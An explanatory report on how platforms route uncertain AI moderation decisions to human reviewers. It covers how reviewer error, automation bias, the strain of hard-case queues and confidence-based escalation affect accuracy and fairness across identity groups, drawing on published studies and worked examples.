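Over 100,000 periods, about 38,000 videos arrive and reviewers see none of them. With no labels, the platform's estimate of a video's harmfulness stays at zero, so it leaves them all up, including roughly 36,000 harmful ones. Each decision to review text makes sense by itself, because reviewing text prevents the most harm per review. But an afternoon of reviewing videos would have given the platform the labels it needed to remove them automatically.

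Lykouris and Weng solve this with a separate queue that holds only one post. When the queue is empty, the platform adds the next post of any type that it can't yet tell is harmful or not on average, and a reviewer takes that post before any other. The one-post limit keeps these reviews from taking up all of the reviewers' time. In the same simulation, the platform soon learned that videos were harmful. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) describes the same trade-off in moderation, where sending more posts to reviewers improves what the model learns but adds to the reviewers' workload.

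Meta has used the optimistic approach in a system that its researchers say it has deployed at scale. As Lykouris and Weng describe it, the system combines the scores of several models. It rescales each score using reviewers' past decisions, adds an allowance for uncertainty and takes the highest result as the post's estimated severity. It then multiplies severity by predicted future views to decide which post the next available reviewer should see. It removes clearly harmful posts automatically. The system updates its rescaling as new decisions arrive, so it can adapt to new trends, but only for the kinds of post that reviewers see. It is unknown whether the system has gaps like the one in the video example. Lykouris and Weng built that example to show what can go wrong, and they had no data from Meta to test it.

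Lykouris and Weng prove that the number of reviews done only to collect labels grows with the logarithm of time, so these reviews take up a shrinking share of the reviewers' work. The proof assumes that each type of post stays as harmful as it was at the start. If a harmless phrase becomes an insult, or a group reclaims a slur, the old labels become misleading while the platform still treats the question as settled. To catch such changes, it would have to keep reviewing some comments that its model is already confident about.

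## What reviewers add and where they err

The accuracy identity in the previous section assumes that reviewers are always right. To drop that assumption, let *h* be the share of escalated comments that reviewers decide wrongly. Without reviewers, the model would have been wrong on a share equal to the review efficiency. The gain therefore depends on the difference between the two error rates:

$$\text{system accuracy}=\text{model accuracy}+\text{review fraction}\times(\text{review efficiency}-h)$$

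If reviewers see 5% of comments, the efficiency is 40% and the reviewers' error rate *h* is 15%, accuracy rises by 0.05 × (0.40 − 0.15), or 1.25 percentage points. Perfect reviewers would raise it by 2 points. On a platform with 100,000 comments a day, reviewers would see 5,000, of which the model got 2,000 wrong and 3,000 right. If they err equally often on both groups, they correct 1,700 mistakes but overturn 450 correct decisions, a net gain of 1,250 correct decisions a day.

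### When review lowers accuracy

When *h* exceeds the review efficiency, the platform would do better to keep the model's decisions. This can happen even with careful reviewers if the model makes few mistakes. At the 9% efficiency of the GitHub field test, for example, reviewers who misjudged one conversation in ten would have made the labels slightly less accurate.

Reviewers who reverse many of the model's decisions may still add more errors than they correct, so a count of reversals doesn't show whether review helps. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of escalated comments and reviewers misjudge 10% of the comments they read. They will reverse 14% of the model's decisions, and about two-thirds of those reversals will be wrong.

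Reviewer error also limits how many comments are worth escalating. The table uses the invented platform from the previous section, now with an *h* of 15%.

| Comments reviewed | Model mistakes in the latest batch | Net corrections from that batch | System accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 48% | 330 | 95.3% |
| 5,000 | 38% | 920 | 96.3% |
| 10,000 | 22% | 350 | 96.6% |
| 20,000 | 10% | −500 | 96.1% |
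| 100,000 | 1.1% | −11,100 | 85.0% |

With perfect reviewers, every extra review helped or did no harm. Here the platform should stop when the next comments contain fewer model mistakes than its reviewers would add, which happens somewhere after 10,000. (The last row is too pessimistic, because reviewers would probably make fewer mistakes on comments that the model finds easy.)

### Why uncertain comments are harder for people too

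A reviewer's average error rate on all comments is probably too low to use for *h*. Part of the model's uncertainty is data uncertainty, which arises from comments that people also disagree about. If the correct label is the majority view and reviewers judge like other raters, a reviewer will be wrong 10% of the time on a comment that splits people nine to one, and 40% of the time when the split is six to four.

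Model uncertainty is different because a reviewer may not share it. For example, a new slang insult may confuse the model but be obvious to a reviewer who knows the word. So *h* depends on how much of each kind of uncertainty is in the queue.

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 Reddit communities. About one in seven belonged to a disputed case, in which at least two moderators (people or bots) had taken opposite actions. The study also measured how well a language model could predict the final decision from the text. Disputes between people were harder to predict than undisputed human decisions, but cases in which a person had overruled a bot were slightly easier.

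Those bots often made crude mistakes. One removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched "tren", a term on its list of banned transgender topics. A person can correct that at a glance. If a platform replaces such a filter with a better model, the easy corrections disappear first, so review efficiency should fall while *h* rises.

The Reddit data are limited as evidence of error because Alipour and colleagues treat the last action in each case as correct, and because the communities, many of them political, had chosen to publish their logs. Moderators who reversed a colleague had served 51 days longer on average. The researchers interpret this as experts correcting less experienced peers, but it could also mean that senior moderators have the final say.

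### How accurate and consistent reviewers are

Platforms' records are a poor measure of how often reviewers err. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) cites the legal scholar Schwemer's point that complaints understate these errors, because many people never appeal a wrong decision. Researchers usually measure agreement between reviewers instead.

*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared the labels of Bluesky's moderation service with those of two of the researchers. When judging rudeness, any two of the three agreed on 83% to 92% of posts. If two reviewers err independently and equally often, these rates imply that each is wrong on about 4% to 9% of posts. The true figure would be higher if they tend to make the same mistakes, and presumably higher still on posts chosen because a model was unsure.

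Language models agreed with the human moderators about as often, on 84% to 91% of posts, so reviewers may have no general advantage over a current model. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's claim that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people. But that figure is an average, and whether escalation helps depends on who does better on the comments that are hard for the model.

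Written rules make reviewers more consistent but don't eliminate disagreement. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judged Arabic posts from Facebook. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.52 when they applied Facebook's standards and 0.37 when they gave their personal opinion.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, found a similar level of agreement, 0.50, among trained native speakers who labelled 540,000 tweets for hate speech. They therefore budget for three reviewers per tweet when they estimate the cost of moderation. They also assume that a moderator reviews 75 to 100 items an hour, or one every 36 to 48 seconds, so a decision by three reviewers takes about two minutes of staff time.

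Having three people review each comment reduces error but leaves less time for other comments. If each reviewer has an independent 15% chance of error, a majority of three is wrong only 6% of the time. But on the invented platform, 5,000 reviews would then cover only 1,667 comments, and the net gain would fall from 1,250 corrections to about 630. Triple review matches the net gain of single review only when a single reviewer errs about 35% of the time. It makes more sense for decisions with serious consequences, or for the most disputed comments, than for the whole queue.

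A second review can also achieve very little. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* describes a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where staff randomly selected 5% to 10% of draft opinions for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back. Legal opinions are very different from toxic comments, but the result is a reason to measure what an extra layer of review adds before paying for it.

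### When reviewers see the model's answer

Many review tools could show the model's score or label beside the comment. The risk is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. Suppose reviewers accept the model's label without further thought on a third of escalated comments and judge the rest as before. They will then correct fewer mistakes and spoil fewer correct decisions, and the net gain will shrink by a third, from 1,250 to about 830. Deference moves the system back towards the accuracy of the model alone. (If reviewers are worse than the model on those comments, this is an improvement.)

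An experiment on classifying news articles shows the effect in both directions. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), participants first classified articles on their own and could then revise their answers after seeing a GPT model's prediction and explanation.

| | Correct before seeing the prediction | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model right | 68% | 76% |
| Model wrong | 26% | 18% |
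| All articles | 47% | about 50% |

The help and the harm almost cancelled out, since the model was right on only 49% of the articles. Participants' confidence also rose by almost the same amount whether the model was right or wrong. Asking reviewers for their own view first may therefore not be enough if they can change it afterwards.

The "before" column also shows that, even without help, participants did much worse on the articles that the model got wrong. If the same is true of toxic comments, people reviewing escalated comments could have a low error rate overall and still miss most of the mistakes they are there to correct.

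Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested whether suggestions from a language model save reviewers time. They asked 410 crowd workers to label themes in excerpts from community conversations, with or without suggestions. In the main dataset, workers without suggestions took 54 seconds per excerpt, while those with suggestions took 66 to 91 seconds, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions adopted many of them and felt more confident in their answers.

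When Schroeder and colleagues used these assisted labels as the correct answers, the language model's measured performance rose significantly. The same could happen on a platform that shows reviewers the model's label and then uses their decisions to evaluate or retrain the model, because the platform would partly be comparing the model with itself.

How much people defer to AI depends on the design of the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. A review tool that lets reviewers approve the model's decision with one click but requires a written reason to overturn it would similarly discourage them from correcting mistakes.

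People sometimes resist the AI's verdict instead. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw an AI verdict and then judged whether a statement was truthful. With a low-accuracy model, they departed much further from verdicts of "deceptive" than from verdicts of "truthful", and the gap generally grew as the AI's stated confidence rose. A "toxic" label is also an accusation, so reviewers might be too ready to overturn it, though nobody has shown that the result applies to moderation.

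Suggestions can also change which side a reviewer favours. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) had 50 participants judge disputes between customers and merchants from Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Participants without suggestions showed five biases towards the more powerful party. Suggestions labelled as AI-generated reduced most of these biases but strengthened one and introduced another. The researchers had actually prepared the suggestions from real moderators' judgements, so the experiment tests the effect of good advice that people believe comes from AI and provides little evidence about the quality of AI advice.

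A platform could show reviewers relevant features of a comment that an existing recommendation doesn't already reflect. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) train a language model to point out such features. They report that these signals improved people's decisions in a preregistered moderation experiment. This seems better suited to escalated comments than showing a label the model is unsure of.

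### What the average experiment shows

Researchers have compared people, AI and the two together on many tasks, including moderation. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone on tasks where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people.

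Most of those experiments predate generative AI, so *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis on experiments with generative systems. It covered 420 papers and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison with the better of the two uses only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects.

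These averages are a stronger argument against showing reviewers a label than against escalation itself. Under escalation, the model decides most comments alone and people take over where it is weakest, which is where the 2024 analysis would predict a gain. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is a correlation across very different experiments, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

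### Help that benefits some groups more than others

Even if AI assistance makes reviewers more accurate overall, it may help more with comments about some groups than with comments about others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues tested this in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), using the prediction sets described earlier, which list all the model's plausible answers.

Researchers have often treated such sets as fair if they contain the correct answer equally often for every group, a standard known as equalized coverage. ("Coverage" here means the share of sets that contain the correct answer, not the share of comments that a model decides alone.) Cresswell and colleagues predicted that this standard would backfire, because the sets for a group that is difficult for the model have to be longer to contain the correct answer as often, and a longer set helps a person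 less.

They recruited 600 people for three tasks:

- naming the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second, with results compared by the age of the person pictured
- naming an occupation from a short biography, compared by gender
- naming the emotion in a voice recording, compared by the speaker's gender

For each task, 50 people worked without help, and another 150 were split equally among three kinds of prediction set. The first kind contained the right answer about 90% of the time overall, and the second did so about 90% of the time for each group separately. The third used a single probability cut-off, chosen to control the average length of the sets. Everyone answered 50 questions after 20 practice ones.

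The sets usually helped, but they helped some groups more than others. For each group, Cresswell and colleagues calculated how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer. The table shows the highest of these figures divided by the lowest, so 1 means equal benefit.

| Task | 90% correct overall | 90% correct for each group | Controlled average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.11 |
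| Biographies | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| Voices | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.02 |

On all three tasks, equalized coverage spread the benefit less equally than ordinary sets did. With photographs, it widened the gap in average set length between age groups from 0.75 to 3.16 answers. The odds of a correct answer rose by 37% for photographs of younger people and fell by 9% for those of older people, although the fall was not statistically significant.

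Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the sets equally long for each group instead. Their results mostly support this, except on the biographies. There, the sets with a controlled average length differed by only 0.01 answers between men and women, but the benefit was still as unequal as under equalized coverage, so set length can't fully explain the inequality.

A set with both labels doesn't help a toxicity reviewer decide, but it is the reason the comment went to a person. Equalized coverage could therefore give a difficult group more human attention. Whether those reviews make outcomes more equal depends on how accurate reviewers are on that group's comments, and the coverage guarantee applies only to the model's sets.

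### Flags that made Wikipedia's moderators more even-handed

A study of Wikipedia gives a more encouraging result. Its volunteer moderators often judge edits partly by the editor's status, and may be suspicious of people who edit without an account, or who have an account but no user page, which suggests that they are new. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) tested whether flags from a machine-learning model would reduce this reliance on status.

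The model estimated the probability that each edit was damaging, and the interface marked edits above certain thresholds with coloured flags. Edits just above a threshold are almost the same as those just below it, except that moderators see a flag. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used this to estimate the flag's effect on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. The table shows how often moderators reverted (undid) edits on either side of a threshold.

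| Flag | Editor | Reverted without the flag | Reverted with the flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Maybe damaging" | No account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| "Maybe damaging" | Account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| "Likely damaging" | No account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| "Likely damaging" | Account | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| "Maybe damaging" | Account, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| "Maybe damaging" | Account and user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

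The "likely damaging" flag cut the gap between editors with and without accounts from 18 percentage points to about 6, even though the model was biased against editors without accounts. Moderators seem to have been giving account holders the benefit of the doubt, and to have done so less once they saw a flag.

The gap between people with and without accounts narrowed because moderators reverted more edits by account holders, not because they reverted fewer by people without accounts. While flags reduced this form of profiling, they increased profiling based on user pages. Among account holders, the "maybe damaging" flag widened the gap between people with and without user pages from under 2 points to almost 11.

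Additional reverts would do little for fairness if they were mistakes. As a rough test for mistakes, TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often a third editor undid the revert. For editors without accounts, that share fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from 3.08% to 2.81% of reverts, so the flag does not seem to have made moderators careless. The researchers detected no change for account holders without user pages.

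The study can't show whether Wikipedia became fairer after it introduced the flags, because it compares only edits near the thresholds. The flags marked the edits with the highest scores, so they resemble escalation by toxicity score more than escalation by uncertainty. Still, the result suggests that a biased model can make people's decisions more equal if it replaces a cruder clue. In the experiments by Cresswell and colleagues, people had no such clue, and the help was better for some groups than for others.

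### The strain of a queue full of hard cases

Under escalation, reviewers no longer get the easy cases. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, notes that the cases left to people are often the most complex and distressing. Large platforms often outsource this work to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, where reviewers work under precarious conditions.

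The comments that are hardest to judge are not always the most distressing. If the model removes an explicit threat at a score of 0.98, no reviewer has to read it. Escalating comments by uncertainty could therefore spare reviewers some of the worst abuse, which escalating by toxicity score would show them first. Reviewers would instead spend their day on veiled insults and ambiguous jokes, which take more thought.

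Strain can also make review less accurate. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which heavy workloads impaired moderators' attention and judgement. If tiredness raised *h* from 15% to 25% in the example at the start of this section, the gain from review would fall from 1.25 percentage points to 0.75. A platform that demands faster decisions to clear a backlog could lose much of the benefit of the extra reviews.

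Researchers are still working out how to measure the harm to reviewers. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) assesses 12 clinical and research measures, including the countries and languages in which they have been validated, which matters because reviewers work in many countries. *HateBuffer* (2025) explores reducing the harm by modifying hate speech before moderators read it, although any change could remove a detail they need for the decision.

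A person added to the process may still be unable to change the outcome. Mahlow (2026, *Factors That Matter*, *Weizenbaum Journal of the Digital Society*) reviewed research from several disciplines and identified 14 factors that influence whether human involvement in moderation is meaningful. Mahlow also found that disciplines define "human in the loop" in considerably different ways, so two platforms can use the phrase for very different arrangements.

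Mahlow also contributed to the code of conduct for platforms in *Strengthening Trust* (Kettemann, Mosene and colleagues, 2025). The code asks platforms to recognise what affects how far they should automate decisions. HBI, a German media research institute, says in its summary, *New Code of Conduct for Human-Machine Decision-Making Processes in Content Moderation*, that the code also covers moderators' mental health, complaint procedures for users and independent evaluation. An evaluator could add comments whose labels have been carefully checked to the review queue and hide the model's label on half of them, to estimate both *h* and the effect of seeing the model's label. Reporting the results separately for comments about different groups would show whether reviewers' mistakes affect some groups more than others.

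## Why errors about some groups escape review

Reviewers can correct only the mistakes that reach them. Escalation by uncertainty never sends them confident errors, which are wrong decisions with scores far from 0.5. If a model's errors about one group are more often confident than its errors about others, review helps that group least, even if the model already treated it worst.

### How a classifier becomes confidently wrong

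A classifier learns which words tend to appear in toxic comments. People often attack gay people, Muslims and other minorities online, so the names of these groups are common in toxic training comments. Dixon, Li and colleagues showed in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) that such imbalances in the training data can bias the model. Early models trained on Wikipedia discussions gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man".

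An invented example shows how the model can become overconfident. Suppose "gay" appears in 6% of toxic training comments and 1% of harmless ones, so the word multiplies the odds of toxicity by six. Without the word, a neutral sentence scores 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9. With it, the odds become 6 to 9 and the score 0.40, which is uncertain enough to send the sentence to a reviewer. Now suppose the sentence also contains "lesbian", which mostly appears in the same training comments. This second word adds little information, but if the model treats it as separate evidence, the odds rise to 36 to 9 and the score to 0.80.

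Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed the Perspective classifier, reported in a slide presentation that a naively trained model gave the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82. A platform that reviews everything scored between 0.2 and 0.9 would still catch this mistake, but one that can review only the 2% of comments nearest 0.5 probably wouldn't.

The problem has not gone away. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested hate speech detectors on text generated by language models. Among the samples about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, so 85% of its flags were mistakes. One of the harmless samples called gay people awesome. (These counts don't include the scores, so some of the 508 might have been close enough to 0.5 to reach a reviewer.)

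A learned association can also make a model miss abuse. If comments that mention Christianity are usually harmless in the training data, the model may give a low score to a comment that attacks Christians. That error is a confident false negative, and the comment stays up.

### Comments about a group and comments by its members

A model can be unfair to people mentioned in comments or to the people who write them. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, uses separate error categories for neutral mentions of a group and for misread dialect. Testers can look for the first kind by changing only the group's name in a sentence, as *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) does. That test doesn't work for dialect, because the model misreads the wording itself.

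In one study cited in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Human raters contributed to the problem, because they were less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them its likely dialect. These errors are hard to find because if raters misread a harmless comment and the model agrees with them, the model's decision counts as correct in testing.

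Models also often misclassify reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which four models correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of these slurs, although they classified almost all harmless swearing correctly. This is probably because the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few slurs used in solidarity.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested newer systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The systems' agreement with these judgements ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, where almost every system scored below zero.

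The models' outputs also showed little sign of uncertainty. When Chance and Chang ran each post three times, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat produced essentially the same explanation every time. A platform that escalates comments when a model's repeated answers differ would therefore have escalated almost none of them. The study used older models and a small sample of 300 posts, so the best current models may do better.

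Mixed-language messages provide more direct evidence that confidence misses some errors. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* compared two escalation rules on such messages:

| Escalation rule | Sent to reviewers | Hateful messages let through | Harmless messages wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low confidence | 41.7% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Two versions of the message lead to different actions | 35.5% | 0.3% | 4.6% |

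Comparing the two versions caught most of the hateful messages that the confidence rule let through, and it needed fewer reviews. But it protected harmless messages less well, so neither rule is better for everyone.

The larger experiments on escalation consider only which groups a comment mentions. Borkan and colleagues had raters label the identities mentioned in 450,000 of the Civil Comments, but nobody recorded the commenters' own identities. A classifier that treats mentions of Black people fairly could still misclassify comments written by Black people.

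### Three ways to measure the inequality

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 comments, 9,000 about group A and 1,000 about group B. Suppose also that reviewers see and correct every error among the uncertain decisions.

| | Errors by the model | Corrected by reviewers | Errors left | Error rate before | Error rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 400 | 300 | 100 | 4.4% | 1.1% |
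| Group B | 200 | 50 | 150 | 20% | 15% |
| Both | 600 | 350 | 250 | 6% | 2.5% |

Review lowers the error rate for both groups and cuts the total error by more than half. But the ratio of B's error rate to A's rises from 4.5 to 13.5, while the difference between them shrinks from 15.6 percentage points to 13.9. A critic and the platform could therefore disagree about whether review increased inequality, and both would be right by their own measure.

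Reviewers corrected 350 of the 600 errors, or 58%. If they had corrected 58% in each group, A's error rate would be 1.9% and B's 8.3%, and the ratio would still be 4.5. Group B has 67 more errors than it would have under a rule that corrected the same total but found errors equally well in both groups. This comparison separates the unfairness of the escalation rule from the unfairness already in the model.

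### The study that established the problem

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar comparison on five datasets. In each dataset, a misleading clue usually goes with a particular answer. The researchers grouped the cases by clue and correct answer, then tracked the group on which the model was least accurate as they let it decide fewer and fewer cases.

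| Task | Misleading clue | Worst group | Accuracy on that group as the model decides fewer cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | Gender | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | Waterbirds on land | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays | A support device, such as a chest tube | Patients with fluid but no device | Rises slightly, then falls |
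| Toxicity in Civil Comments | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention it | Mixed |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Words such as "no" and "never" | Mostly neutral pairs with such words | Rises slowly |

In the X-ray task, a model can learn to look for a chest tube because doctors often use one to treat fluid around the lungs. It then misses untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

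Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. Even where the worst group gained, it gained less than the other groups. On the sentence task, letting the model decide only the half of cases in which it was more confident raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

Jones and colleagues compared these results with a "group-agnostic reference". At each threshold, the reference makes the same number of right and wrong decisions as the real system, but draws them at random from all of the model's right and wrong decisions, regardless of group. It can serve only as a benchmark, because it requires knowing which decisions are wrong. The real systems did substantially worse than the reference on the worst groups. Replacing the ordinary score with Monte Carlo dropout, described earlier, gave similar, slightly worse results.

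### Why confidence works worse for the worst group

To explain the pattern, Jones and colleagues gave each decision a margin, which combines the model's confidence with whether it was right:

$$\text{margin}=\pm\,\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to its chosen label. The sign is plus if the label was right and minus if it was wrong. A toxic comment scored 0.96 has a margin of about 1.6, and a harmless comment with the same score has a margin of about −1.6. Escalation removes the decisions with margins near zero and leaves the model with those at both ends, including the confident errors at the negative end. In all five datasets, the worst group had a disproportionate share of these errors.

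The main theorem applies when a group's margins follow a symmetric distribution from a broad family that includes the normal distribution. In that case, raising the threshold increases the model's accuracy on the decisions it keeps if the model is right about more than half of the group, and lowers that accuracy if it is right about less than half.

For example, if margins follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the model is right 69% of the time. Escalating every decision with a margin between −1 and 1 raises its accuracy on the rest to 82%. If the average is −0.5, the model is right 31% of the time, and the same rule lowers its accuracy on the rest to 18%.

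A model can be 95% accurate overall and still be wrong about most of a group, because these groups are defined partly by the correct answer. For example, one group might be the toxic comments on a particular subject, and the model could miss most of them.

Above 50%, escalation can still widen the difference. Jones and colleagues prove that if two groups' bell-shaped margin curves differ only in position, the worse-off group never does better than under the group-agnostic reference. Suppose group A's average margin is 2 and group B's is 0.5, again with a standard deviation of 1. The model is wrong about 2.3% of A and 31% of B. Escalating decisions with margins between −1 and 1 catches 94% of A's errors but only 78% of B's. This can happen even if the model isn't especially overconfident about B, because a group with more errors also tends to have more errors far from the undecided point.

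The worst group can do better than the reference at every threshold only if a much larger share of its cases is borderline. If its error rate is 4.5 times that of the other groups, its share of cases exactly at the undecided point must be at least 4.5 times theirs. This rarely happened in the researchers' simulations.

Real margin curves are often lopsided, and the theorems don't cover all of them. The bird and X-ray models were right more than half the time on their worst groups, yet their accuracy on those groups eventually fell as they decided fewer cases. Jones and colleagues left this as an open question.

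### The mixed result on toxic comments

The Civil Comments result is the most relevant to moderation and the least clear. The model did worst on toxic comments that mention Christianity, which made up only 2,446 of 269,038 training comments. As the model decided fewer comments, its accuracy on this group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. All the comments in this group are toxic, so every error is a toxic comment judged harmless, and the result provides no evidence about harmless comments that a platform wrongly removes.

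Some of the model's confident errors may have been reasonable decisions on comments whose labels were disputed. Jones and colleagues found that accuracy also rose unusually slowly on two groups of comments when they used a model trained to treat groups more equally. When they excluded comments that only 50% to 60% of raters had called toxic, the results looked more like those on the other datasets.

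### When the model looks worse but the system improves

The accuracy figures from Jones and colleagues cover only the decisions left to the model. Reviewers' decisions also affect a platform's users, and the model's accuracy on its remaining decisions can fall while overall accuracy rises. In the example with groups A and B, suppose reviewers had to read 300 comments about group B to find its 50 uncertain errors. The model decides the other 700 and gets 150 wrong. Its error rate rises from 20% to 21.4%, although the error rate for the model and reviewers together falls to 15%.

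The model's own error rate rises because only 17% of the escalated comments were errors, compared with 20% of all comments about B. The system still improves because perfect reviewers never turn a right decision into a wrong one. Real reviewers sometimes do, so suppose they misjudge 25% of the comments they read, and read 700 comments about group A to find its 300 uncertain errors.

| | Error rate, model alone | With perfect reviewers | With reviewers who misjudge 25% |
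| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 4.4% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| Group B | 20% | 15% | 22.5% |

The same reviewers, with the same error rate for both groups, help A and harm B. Any bias they had against B would increase the harm.

Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models*, measured the fairness of a whole system, made up of a model and simulated reviewers who were always right. The system classified tweets in two dialects of English as happy or sad and identified people's occupations from their biographies. As the researchers replaced more of the uncertain predictions with correct answers, results generally became more equal across groups. This is encouraging, but perfect reviewers would always close the gap if they checked every prediction.

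### Groups that receive more review

In the example, reviewers see 30% of the comments about group B and only 8% of those about group A, but the model had already classified most of the group B comments they see correctly.

A model with too little data about a group may be uncertain about its members instead of confidently wrong. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, discuss this in relation to loans and criminal risk assessments. People from under-represented groups may have incomplete credit histories, so the model is unsure about them more often. More of their applications then go to manual review, where they wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about small subgroups, and notes that some newer methods try to balance how often a model declines to decide for each group.

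In moderation, the equivalent is a language the model handles poorly. In the test of mixed-language messages, the confidence rule sent 78.6% of Tamil messages to reviewers. A platform without enough Tamil-speaking reviewers would leave those users waiting. Counting escalations by group can reveal this problem but not confident errors, because a group can have many confident errors and very few escalations.

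### Calibration and escalation for eight identities

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) provides the most detailed results on toxicity. Surana trained DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on 160,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on another 20,000. The model's expected calibration error was only 0.013 overall, but it was higher for every identity group.

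| Comments that mention | Test comments | Calibration error | Extra errors compared with comments that mention no group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No identity group | 18,217 | 0.010 | – |
| White people | 276 | 0.087 | 19.9 points |
| Black people | 146 | 0.095 | 16.7 points |
| Gay and lesbian people | 129 | 0.096 | 16.5 points |
| Jewish people | 83 | 0.144 | 11.6 points |
| Muslims | 247 | 0.071 | 9.3 points |
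| Men | 506 | 0.043 | 5.1 points |
| Christians | 474 | 0.042 | 3.8 points |
| Women | 566 | 0.039 | 3.6 points |

The overall figure hides these differences because more than 90% of comments mention no group. But the calibration errors for the small groups are probably overestimated. Surana sorted the scores into 15 bands, so most bands contain very few comments about Jewish people. With 83 comments, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of roughly 0.1 by chance. Surana's confidence intervals all exclude zero, but resampling the same comments doesn't remove this upward bias. The differences in error rates are stronger evidence that the model treats the groups unequally.

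Escalation worked very well on average. When the model decided only the 70% of comments it was most confident about, its error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. The last four columns show how much higher the error rate was for comments about each group than for comments that mention none of the groups.

| Coverage | Overall error | White people | Muslims | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
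| 100% | 5.35% | 19.9 points | 9.3 points | 3.6 points | 5.1 points |
| 90% | 2.41% | 13.1 points | 2.2 points | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 80% | 1.26% | 13.5 points | 0.8 points | 1.1 points | −0.2 points |
| 70% | 0.75% | 11.4 points | 3.7 points | 0.1 points | −0.3 points |

Surana reports that the error rate for comments mentioning white people stayed at 14% or more at every level of coverage, but the table implies a rate of about 12% at 70% coverage, perhaps because Surana calculated the two figures differently. Either way, escalation cut the overall error rate by 86% but the rate for these comments by only about half. The gaps for women and men, however, almost disappeared.

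These error rates again cover only the comments left to the model. If reviewers made no mistakes, the whole system's error rate on comments about white people would be lower than 12%, because some of those comments went to review. The 12% also comes from a very small sample, with probably fewer than two dozen wrong decisions.

If the same cut-off applied to all comments, most of the remaining errors must be toxic comments that the model scored close to 0. Surana suggests instead that they are harmless comments with high scores, such as one that says someone's skin is "white like the Clintons", which scored 0.91. But only one harmless comment about white people (0.5% of them) scored above 0.9. At 70% coverage, the model was probably at least 95% sure of every decision it kept, judging by how rarely it was wrong on comments just below the cut-off, so a harmless comment scored 0.91 would have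 gone to a reviewer.

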